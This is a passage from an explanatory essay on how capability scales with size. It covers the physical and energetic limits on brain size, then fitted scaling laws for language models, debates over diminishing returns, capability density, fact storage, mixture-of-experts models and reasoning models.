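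Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, looked for the same pattern in diffusion scans of 138 people. In larger brains, connections within each half were stronger, but connections between the halves were only marginally stronger. The result held for men and women separately, so it isn't just due to the difference in average brain size between the sexes.

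Comparisons across species suggest a similar conclusion. Hofman notes that larger brains have more distinct cortical areas, and Ardesch and colleagues found greater differences in wiring between the two halves of larger primate brains. So as brains grow, they gain capacity, but their parts also become more specialised and slower to exchange information.

### Energy use grows in step with neurons

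The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, argues that it uses this much because people have a great many neurons, not because large brains need disproportionately more energy. She combined published measurements of glucose use in awake animals with neuron counts for the mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. The number of neurons varied about 1,200-fold across these species, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold and showed no trend with brain size.

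By her estimate, a brain uses about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. That comes to 516 kilocalories a day for the human brain, or about 25 watts. Hofman gives a lower figure of 15 watts. Doubling the number of neurons would require roughly another 516 kilocalories a day. If the rest of the body used the same amount of energy as before, the brain's share would rise from 20 to about 33 percent.

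Herculano-Houzel estimates that a neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, where most neurons are. A billion extra cortical neurons would therefore need about 16 kilocalories a day, rather than the average of 6. If the number of cortical neurons best tracks intelligence, the most useful neurons may also use the most energy.

A brain's energy use grows in proportion to its number of neurons, and more slowly than its volume. Karbowski reports that the energy use of mammalian brains grows as their volume to the power of about 0.85, so a brain a hundred times larger uses only about 50 times as much energy. A whole body a hundred times larger uses about 31 times as much, so an animal would find it harder to feed its brain if brain and body grew by the same factor. But these figures don't imply that each additional neuron uses more energy than the last.

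Neurons in larger brains tend to have longer axons and more synapses, which take energy to maintain and use. Karbowski estimates from metabolic data that neurons compensate by firing less often, so each one uses about as much energy as a neuron in a smaller brain but sends fewer signals. By his formula, a cortex a hundred times larger has an average firing rate half as high. If that estimate is right, total activity grows more slowly than the number of neurons as brains get larger.

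Most of the brain's energy goes to signalling. Karbowski cites measurements in rats and people in which signalling used about four times as much energy as the brain's other upkeep, or about 80 percent of the total. Scientific American reported the same share for the human cortex. This energy is used mainly to pump ions back across membranes after neurons have been active, and to recycle the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Karbowski attributes more than half of the cortex's energy use to synapses alone. A network that added connections and used them at the same rate would therefore need extra energy continuously to run them, as well as energy to grow them.

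### A maximum size for the primate brain

Hofman combines the growth of grey and white matter into a model with an actual limit. He fitted one power law to the cortical grey matter of monkeys, apes and humans, and another to their white matter. Grey matter grew almost in proportion to brain volume, with an exponent of 0.985, while white matter grew with an exponent of 1.241. Whatever these two leave over must hold the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum and the brain stem. If V is brain volume in cubic centimetres, the volume left over is:

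S = V − 0.506 × V^0.985 − 0.0627 × V^1.241

The exponents are Hofman's. The two constants are set to reproduce his results, a peak of about 366 cubic centimetres and a fall to zero at about 8,750.

| Brain volume (cm³) | Cortical grey matter | White matter | Volume left for the rest (cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (human) | 45% | 36% | 262 |
| 2,800 | 45% | 42% | 354 |
| 3,575 | 45% | 45% | 366 |
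| 6,200 | 44% | 51% | 262 |
| 8,750 | 44% | 56% | 0 |

As a small brain grows, every part of it can grow too. But white matter takes up a growing share of the brain, and beyond 3,575 cubic centimetres the cortex expands by more than the brain as a whole, so the other structures have to shrink. At 8,750 cubic centimetres, the brain would consist entirely of cortex and its wiring. Such a brain could not work, because the cortex needs the other structures to receive most of its input and to control the body.

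The volume of the structures outside the cortex peaks at two to three times the size of the human brain, and Hofman takes this peak as the point of maximum processing capacity. This assumes that the capacity of the whole brain falls once those structures begin to shrink, which the model does not establish because it only calculates volume. A brain of 6,200 cubic centimetres would still have as much room for those structures as the human brain does today, and it would have more than four times as much cortical grey matter. Such a brain might suffer from long delays, or its larger cortex might need more support from the other structures, but the volumes alone don't show that it would be less capable.

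The numbers are also sensitive to the exponent, because a small error in a slope fitted to existing primates becomes a large one when the line is extended well beyond the largest of them. If white matter grew with an exponent of 1.18, close to what several primate studies have found for white matter against grey matter, and the human proportions stayed as in the table, the peak would move to about 6,800 cubic centimetres and the limit to about 17,000.

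Two other models that Hofman describes put the best size nearer to our own. In the first, fibres to and from a fold of the cortex must pass through the opening at its base, and the total area of these openings peaks at a brain size of about 2,800 cubic centimetres. Further growth would add cortical surface but leave less room for the fibres that connect it. The second, by Cochrane and colleagues, calculates how much information a human-like brain could process per second, given its connectivity and the speed of its axons. It puts the human brain's capacity 20 to 30 percent below the optimum, which lies at about twice the present volume, so doubling the brain's size would bring a relatively small gain.

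The three agree, which is some evidence that a primate brain would gain little from growing far beyond two or three times its present size. They are not wholly independent, though, because all of them consider only larger versions of the present type of brain. Hofman says that his limit assumes a constant design and accepts that new structures or greater specialisation could change it.

That assumption matters because other mammals show that a brain can work at a size the primate model rules out. The African elephant's brain, at 4.6 kilograms, is larger than Hofman's optimum for primates. Karbowski gives about 10 kilograms for the sperm whale's, which is more than 9,000 cubic centimetres and beyond the size at which a primate brain would have room only for cortex. As far as reliable counts go, these animals have fewer cortical neurons than people, so they don't show that a larger brain would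 be more intelligent.

### Physics, bodies and food

The firmest limits come from geometry and the way axons work. Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain, and an axon can carry them faster only by taking up more space. No change in diet or anatomy outside the skull would remove this trade-off, but its severity depends on the biological material. A machine also needs time to send signals over a distance, but it doesn't have to use axons.

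Heat apparently does not limit the size of brains. Karbowski calculates that blood removes heat fast enough to keep the cortex well below 43–44°C, the temperature at which neurons suffer permanent damage. The axons and dendrites in grey matter would have to be about ten times thinner before they heated the tissue that much. He expects blood to keep much larger brains cool enough too, as long as blood flow and energy use follow their present trends. Hofman cites a similar estimate that heat and energy supply alone would not constrain the human brain until it was at least ten times its present size.

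That estimate assumes a body able to supply such a brain. Blood vessels take up only about 4 percent of the human brain, and Hofman argues that the heart and circulation could evolve to deliver more blood at higher pressure. A narrow pelvis limits the size of a newborn's head, but much of the brain's growth can happen after birth, so he argues that adults could have larger brains without a radical change in prenatal development. This would require a longer childhood and later reproduction, which natural selection may not favour even if the larger brain works well.

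Food is a limit of the same kind. Herculano-Houzel notes that the available energy could restrict how large brains evolve to be, particularly among primates. A wild ape would have to find another 516 kilocalories every day, including in bad seasons. If it could not, it would have less energy for its muscles, its gut or its young. Brains may therefore stop getting larger at the greatest size an animal can feed and raise, well below the greatest size that could still think.

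## How much capability does a doubling of parameters buy?

Nobody can double the connections in a brain and measure what the animal gains, but researchers can run a similar experiment on language models. They train one design at many sizes and record each model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text. They have found steep diminishing returns. According to the first widely used formula, doubling the parameters lowers loss by about 5 percent. According to its successor, the same doubling lowers a large model's loss by less than 1 percent. The practical value of such a gain is harder to judge, because loss doesn't measure how well a model does a job.

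### Two formulas for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers that the network can process. When the models had plenty of data and training time, their loss followed a power law:

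L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and L is the loss in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 percent.

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,100, times as many parameters, by the 2^(1/a) rule from the first section. The formula gives a 1.5-billion-parameter model a loss of 2.30, so reaching 1.15 would take nearly 14 trillion parameters.

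Kaplan and colleagues did not expect the trend to continue that far. The loss cannot fall to zero because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "She opened the", and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. Their measurements showed no levelling off, but their formulas for data and for compute began to contradict each other at about a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats. They suggested that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of how unpredictable text is, and warned that these figures were highly uncertain. If the estimate is about right, adding parameters could not bring the loss down to 1.15.

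Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the unpredictable part its own term. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. The first term, E, is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. The second is the extra loss because a network with N parameters can't match the ideal predictor, even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

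The constants in that paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of points on a published graph, then refitted the formula. One of the original researchers confirmed that their team's fitting program had stopped too early.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
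|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α (parameters) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β (data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Parameters needed to halve the second term | 7.7 times as many | 7.3 times as many |
| Data needed to halve the third term | 11.4 times as much | 6.7 times as much |

The correction changed E and β significantly but barely changed α, the exponent that matters most here. It also lowered the number of training tokens a builder should use per parameter from about 70 to about 20, which matches the results of the other two methods in the original paper.

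Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. Chinchilla was more capable with a quarter of the connections, so capability does not depend on the number of connections alone.

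For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both by about the same factor. Part of the disagreement arises because Kaplan's team excluded embedding parameters from its count and Hoffmann's team included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the disagreement in networks of only two layers by counting the parameters both ways.

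### Nine thousand times as many parameters, or seven?

Both formulas describe the same kind of network. The first requires 9,100 times as many parameters to halve the whole loss, while the second requires 7.3 times as many to halve only the part of the loss that comes from having too few parameters.

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.974 nats, of which 1.817 is irreducible, 0.082 comes from the limited number of parameters and 0.075 from the limited data. A version with 7.3 times as many parameters, or about 510 billion, would cut the 0.082 to 0.041, reducing the total loss by only about 2 percent. Kaplan's formula predicts a fall of 14 percent from the same enlargement, even though its exponent is smaller.

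The next table shows how this happens. It uses the corrected formula and assumes unlimited data, so that only the first two terms remain.

| Parameters | Loss from having too few parameters | Total loss | Fall in total loss from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.61 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.17 | 3.5% |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.98 | 1.7% |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.89 | 0.8% |

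Each doubling removes 21 percent of the loss in the second column, whatever the size of the model. But that loss makes up a shrinking share of the total, so each doubling reduces the total loss by less. Kaplan's formula predicts a fall of 5.1 percent at every size. That is between the figures in the first two rows, which cover models about the size of the larger ones that Kaplan and colleagues trained. A single power law fitted to models of that size would therefore have an exponent close to theirs, even if the second formula were exactly right. Barkeshli and colleagues found the same effect in their own data, showing that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent appear less than half its actual size.

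Loss above the irreducible level, E, is the better measure of what a network still has to learn, since no network can remove the rest. Nobody can observe E directly, so researchers infer it by extending a fitted curve to infinite size. Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.23 nats with the original constants and 0.16 with the corrected ones, a large difference in the estimated room for improvement. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the same formula to models of particle collisions, where it fits almost equally well with E anywhere from 0 to about 0.2. A higher E went with a different data exponent.

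The compute required grows by more than a factor of 7.3, because a larger network also needs more data to make good use of its size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Halving both the parameter term and the data term takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the data, or about 49 times the compute.

The irreducible loss comes from the text, not the network, so it limits prediction equally for a person, a huge model and a crowd of small models. Other abilities don't necessarily level off at the same point. A model can be as good as possible at guessing which of several reasonable words comes next and still have room to improve at checking a proof.

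### How well the formulas have held up

Power laws with an irreducible term have predicted the loss of models much larger than those they were fitted to. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes how OpenAI used one to forecast GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code. The forecast was accurate, although the curve was fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This is good evidence that such a curve can hold over a long range, though this one related loss to compute and not to parameters alone.

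Later work has challenged the exact form of Hoffmann's formula. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a refined law, Farseer, and reports that it fits and extrapolates significantly better. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both older formulas. On one large collection of training runs, it cut the error in predicting the loss of models larger than those used for the fit by about two-thirds. For predictions furthest beyond the data, however, it did about as well as Hoffmann's formula. Barkeshli and colleagues propose replacing the formula for such predictions with a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D. Its predictions were considerably more accurate.

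All of these replacements still show diminishing returns, but they make it risky to rely on the third decimal place of an exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of the models already trained, because other conditions can produce other slopes. The formula is reliable for predicting the effect of the next doubling or two, but much less reliable for a network a thousand times larger.

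### Why are the exponents so small?

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of their scaling laws. Several later theories explain the slow improvement in quite different ways.

One approach treats learning as approximating a complicated surface. Suppose the right prediction depends on d independent features of the text, and the network divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, with one answer per cell. Halving the width of every cell takes 2^d times as many cells. If the error is proportional to the width of a cell and each cell takes a fixed number of parameters, the error falls as N^(−1/d). With 13 features the exponent would be 0.077, almost exactly Kaplan's. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a more general version in which the exponent also increases with the smoothness of the surface and with how well the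 network reuses its parameters. The theory easily explains small exponents, but it is hard to test on language because nobody can yet count the relevant features independently.

Another explanation is that most of what remains to be learned is rare. Suppose a network learns patterns in order of frequency, and the i-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.1. After the network learns the first m patterns, its error rate is proportional to m^−0.1. Doubling the number of patterns it knows then removes only about 7 percent of the remaining errors, because the new patterns are rare.

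*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the interference, mentioned in the first section, between concepts that share units. A model may work with more than fifty thousand tokens, and a much larger number of abstract concepts, in a space of a few thousand dimensions (the model's width). Each concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The space has room for only as many fully separate directions as it has dimensions, so the others must overlap, and one concept then partly activates another. This sharing of space is called superposition.

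When a network packs many directions into m dimensions as evenly as possible, the square of the typical overlap between two directions is about 1/m. The loss from this overlap is therefore proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. Liu and colleagues first showed this in a small artificial network, where they could control how much superposition occurred. With strong superposition, the loss fell as about 1/m for a wide range of concept frequencies, but with weak superposition, how it fell depended on how common each concept was, as in the theory of rare patterns.

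They then examined four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size was inversely proportional to the models' width raised to the power of 0.91, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

Widening a model takes many more parameters, though. Each layer of a transformer links every unit to every unit of the next stage, so the number of connections in a layer grows with the square of the width. Brains avoid this pattern of full connection. Wider models usually also have more layers. In the Chinchilla series, Liu and colleagues found that the number of parameters grew as the width to the power of 2.52, so doubling the width took about 5.7 times as many parameters. If loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the width, then it is proportional to N^−0.40, where N is the number of parameters. This is reasonably close to the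 measured N^−0.35.

That calculation takes the relation between width and parameters from existing models instead of deriving it. Liu and colleagues say they can't predict the parameter exponent because they have no theory of what extra layers contribute. This gap matters for large models because, they observe, builders going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters have mostly added layers. They also suggest that widening is reaching its limits because it has become inefficient, though it is still possible.

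Many theories hold that loss follows a power law because language does, with a few very common words and many rare ones. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this using data with no such pattern. They joined about 8,000 points at random with some 50,000 lines and trained small transformers to predict the next stop on a random walk from point to point. The loss still followed a power law, so the data does not need to follow one. The parameter exponent averaged about 1.03, so each doubling of the parameters removed roughly half the excess loss. When they trained networks on simplified imitations of language, the parameter exponent changed steadily with the complexity of the data.

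Those results challenge the hypothesis in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, while changes to a network's design or data change only the constants in front. The hypothesis might still hold for ordinary language models trained on ordinary text. In that case, a better design would lower the whole curve, but each further doubling would remove the same share of the excess loss as before. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead attributes the data exponent to the text itself and calculates it from two measurements: how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as a model sees more of the preceding text, and how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. The calculation has no adjustable constants, but it doesn't determine the parameter exponent.

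The theories disagree about whether a better design could raise the exponent. This seriously limits how well we can extend today's curve to much larger minds, because a small change in the exponent has a large effect over many doublings.

### Toby Ord's scaling paradox

In January 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used these exponents to argue that the returns to scale are extremely poor, even though AI has improved impressively as companies have enlarged their models. He calls this contrast the scaling paradox.

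Ord defines accuracy as one divided by loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Kaplan's exponent for compute is 0.050, so compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. By the same reasoning, the number of parameters must grow as roughly the 13th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow this steeply. Ord makes the same point with actual models. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was noticeably better than the last, but people in most fields would expect that from 70 times the resources.

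Ord argues that returns diminish, but he doesn't conclude that scaling must stop, and he leaves open whether it becomes unaffordable. Companies had spent so little on early models that they could increase spending thousands of times over, and a system able to do a large share of human work might repay even that. Revenue could also rise much faster than accuracy. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) is more pessimistic. It puts typical exponents at 0.05 to 0.10 and accepts that they set no formal limit on scaling, but calls growth on these terms unsustainable.

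The million-fold figure depends heavily on Ord's definition of accuracy. By that definition, an ideal predictor, with a loss of 1.817 nats, would be only 9 percent more accurate than Chinchilla. But an ideal predictor would have to continue a proof, a chess game or a medical history as well as the preceding text allows, which would probably take far more ability than Chinchilla had. If so, a few hundredths of a nat can separate very different levels of capability. Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that even a small reduction in the distance to the irreducible loss might greatly improve quality.

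Ord finds Hoffmann's results worse than Kaplan's, because the curve flattens and each further gain in accuracy takes more compute than a power law would predict. He is right about total loss, but halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute instead of a million times. That is still a large increase, and nobody has shown that halving the excess loss doubles any useful ability. The million-fold figure does not measure capability, though both measures support the claim that capability grows more slowly than its inputs.

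### Small gains over many steps

Sinha and colleagues reply to Ord differently. They accept that the gains on each step are small but argue that these gains add up over a long task. Their argument uses the p^t formula from the first section, which assumes that any error ruins the task.

A model that is 99 percent accurate per step completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the probability is 0.999^100, or 90 percent. The two models would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps, but only the second would be reliable enough to be useful to an employer who needed the whole task done. At 1,000 steps, the first model almost never succeeds, while the second succeeds 37 percent of the time.

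The calculation shows that a small gain in accuracy can be valuable, but not that it takes few extra parameters. When errors are rare, the length of task that a model completes half the time is inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the error rate falls in proportion to the parameter term in the corrected formula, each doubling of the parameters lengthens the task by 27 percent, and a task ten times as long takes about 750 times as many parameters. Measured this way, capability still grows more slowly than the number of connections, so the reply doesn't refute the argument's second step, though the tenfold gain may well be worth the extra parameters.

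Experiments by Sinha and colleagues give the reply some direct support. They compared models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from two families on a task of keeping a running total, and the gains from size did not appear to shrink. They had at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law, so they did not offer an exponent.

The same experiments show that the formula is too optimistic for models that answer directly. The best of them, with 32 billion parameters, failed more than half the time within 15 turns. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models handled long inputs better, but they still made more errors after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

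Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps leading models of 2025 could carry out in a single turn with at least 80 percent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be about 99.99 percent accurate per step and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95 percent, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for GPT-5 completing five times as many steps.

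But adding up numbers from a list is much simpler than most work. Real tasks may allow several correct approaches, and a worker can often notice and undo a mistake. Fixing mistakes makes long tasks easier than the formula implies, though steps of uneven difficulty can make them harder. Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### The measured trends of 2025 and 2026

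Tests of realistic work do show rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that this horizon doubled about every 7 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

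In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May it was warning that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models had reached about that level by then, so the chart can no longer show clearly whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Another Epoch analysis from the same month found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Steady progress on this index doesn't mean that the returns on resources have been steady. Ord cites an earlier estimate by Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year and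 that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed to about a third each year. If inputs kept multiplying at similar rates, each multiplication by the same factor added a roughly constant number of points, much as in the chess ratings discussed earlier.

Neither trend isolates the effect of doubling the parameters, because builders changed the number of parameters, the data, the training methods and the running time together. Under the illustrative assumption above, doubling the length of a task takes 7.3 times as many parameters. If parameters alone drove the METR trend, in which task length doubles every 89 days, their number would have to grow about 3,500-fold each year, far more than fourfold growth in training compute could support. So either accuracy per step improves much faster with size than the parameter term does, or most of the growth came from other changes.

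Sinha and colleagues report a clear case of the second kind. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn when it did not write out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same network trained to reason before it answers, completed more than 100 steps with the same number of parameters.

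## Can a model become more capable without more parameters?

DeepSeek-R1 is one of several examples. Since 2023, small models have repeatedly matched much larger, slightly older ones on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. The main exception is recall of obscure facts, which closely follows the number of parameters and has hardly improved in models of a given size.

### The same score with fewer parameters

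Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much capability open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) get out of each parameter. They trained a series of small reference models and estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to reach any given test score. They then defined a model's capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

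A 4-billion-parameter model has a density of 3 if it scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model. The reference models that were actually trained all had fewer than a billion parameters, too few to do well on most tests, so the team used two formulas to estimate how larger ones would score. The first predicts loss from size, and the second, fitted to stronger models, predicts scores from loss.

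The team used five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best small models of 2024 reached about 3. For example, MiniCPM-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with about 35 percent as many parameters. A later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and put the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls to about one eleventh in a year.

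Density can be added to the power law from the first section. If ρ is density, then:

C = k × (ρN)^a

At any given date, extra connections still bring diminishing returns, but raising the density ρ has the same effect as raising N. If a = 1/10, a builder needs either 1,024 times as many connections or ten doublings of density, which would take about three years at the measured rate.

The trend can't continue for long. If it did, a single parameter would match today's 70-billion-parameter models in about ten and a half years.

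Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But the amount of text probably explains only a small part of the rise. Under the corrected loss formula in the previous section, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens does as well as an 18-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion. The extra text therefore reduces the parameters needed by a factor of 2.3, while density rose more than thirtyfold. The rest must come from better text, better methods, or training that resembles the tests. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models to well-known tests, which inflates the scores.

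Shrinking an existing model usually doesn't raise its density. Xiao and colleagues looked at models made by pruning (removing less important units) or distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). Only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than the model it came from.

### How fast do training methods improve?

A related question is how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on it, and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

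To separate better methods from more compute, they used three generations of Llama. The models within a generation differ in size but share the same training recipe, so the team could fit a line to each generation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The averages were k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which give a factor of about 6 a year.

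This estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The three generations gave factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range ran from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the factor of 20, which comes from Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale, but did not have enough data to test this.

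If a builder cuts training compute sixfold by reducing parameters and training tokens by the same factor, the number of parameters falls only 2.4-fold, because training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. The densing law gives a much larger reduction in parameters, partly because many builders train small models on far more text than would minimise training compute. They accept the extra training because a small model takes less compute to run.

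### Facts take up space

A short procedure, such as long multiplication, can solve an unlimited number of problems. But nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so a model has to store it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested whether facts follow the densing law, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The hardest questions included some about the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

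Li also estimated how much the scores of same-sized open models rose each month, on these questions and on four standard tests.

| Test | Main content | Number of models | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | school, university and professional subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
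| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |
| Li's questions | facts from common to very obscure | 100 | 0.13 points |

The gain of 0.13 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li calculates that it would have been about 1.3 points if the densing law applied to facts. Newer models therefore solve science problems much better than older models of the same size but store few extra facts. The developers reported the GPQA Diamond scores themselves, so some of the gain on that test may come from training that resembles it or from longer reasoning.

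Li's paper is a single-author preprint. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that the scoring in the preprint's first version differed from the method Li had described. Li then changed the scoring and removed 89 flawed questions. The flat trend on SimpleQA gives the result some independent support, but it is based on only ten models.

The amount of information a parameter can hold also seems to be limited. Li cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter by Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, and one of about 3.6 bits by Morris and colleagues. Choosing one year from a plausible range of 500 takes about 9 bits, so each founding year would take up 2.5 to 4.5 parameters. A better training method could use more of this capacity but could not exceed it.

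A model that can search the web or a collection of documents can answer questions about facts that its parameters don't hold. Search makes the whole system more capable without adding connections to the network, though each search takes time.

### Storing many parameters but using only a few

In many of the largest models, the number of parameters stored is very different from the number used at any moment. An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses nearly all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, in four steps:

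1. In place of one large block of units, a layer has many smaller blocks, called experts.
2. When a token reaches the layer, a small network called the router gives each expert a score for that token.
3. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores.
4. It adds their outputs together, giving more weight to higher-scoring experts, and passes the result on. Another router makes a new choice at the next such layer.

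Suppose a layer has 64 experts of 100 million parameters each and runs four of them per token. It stores 6.4 billion parameters but uses only 400 million for each token, which are called its active parameters. Running a network takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so the idle experts add almost no computation, though they still take up memory.

The French AI company Mistral lists its open model Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion, or about 5 percent, are active (Mistral, 2026). The previous model, Mistral Large 3 from December 2025, had 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active (Mistral, 2025). The total grew by 56 percent, but the active number grew by only 27 percent. Li gives totals of about 1 trillion for Kimi K2.5 and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, two other open models of 2026.

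A model's knowledge of facts depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. Li found that among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 41 percent for active parameters. An expert that is idle for one token still stores knowledge that may be useful for another. A builder can therefore add knowledge without proportionally increasing the arithmetic per token, which weakens the link between connections and running costs in the argument's third step.

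Outsiders can't check how much the best closed models have grown, because most of their developers don't publish parameter counts. Li's method gives a rough estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method also counts a refusal to answer as ignorance. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at only 236 billion, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller network.

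### Thinking for longer instead of growing

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do before it answers. If it writes out its working first, each intermediate result becomes input for another pass through the same parameters. This lets the model take many more steps in sequence without any new connections.

This lets a builder use a smaller model and run it for longer. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 500 tokens uses about 10^14 operations. A model with 10 billion active parameters can write 5,000 tokens for roughly the same amount. The smaller model may do better on a long calculation because it can write down and check more steps.

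Ho and colleagues found that every model that set a new high score on their scale between October 2024 and their study in late 2025 was a reasoning model. o1-mini, which OpenAI offered as a small, cheap reasoning model, scored 2.16, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a very large model that answered directly.

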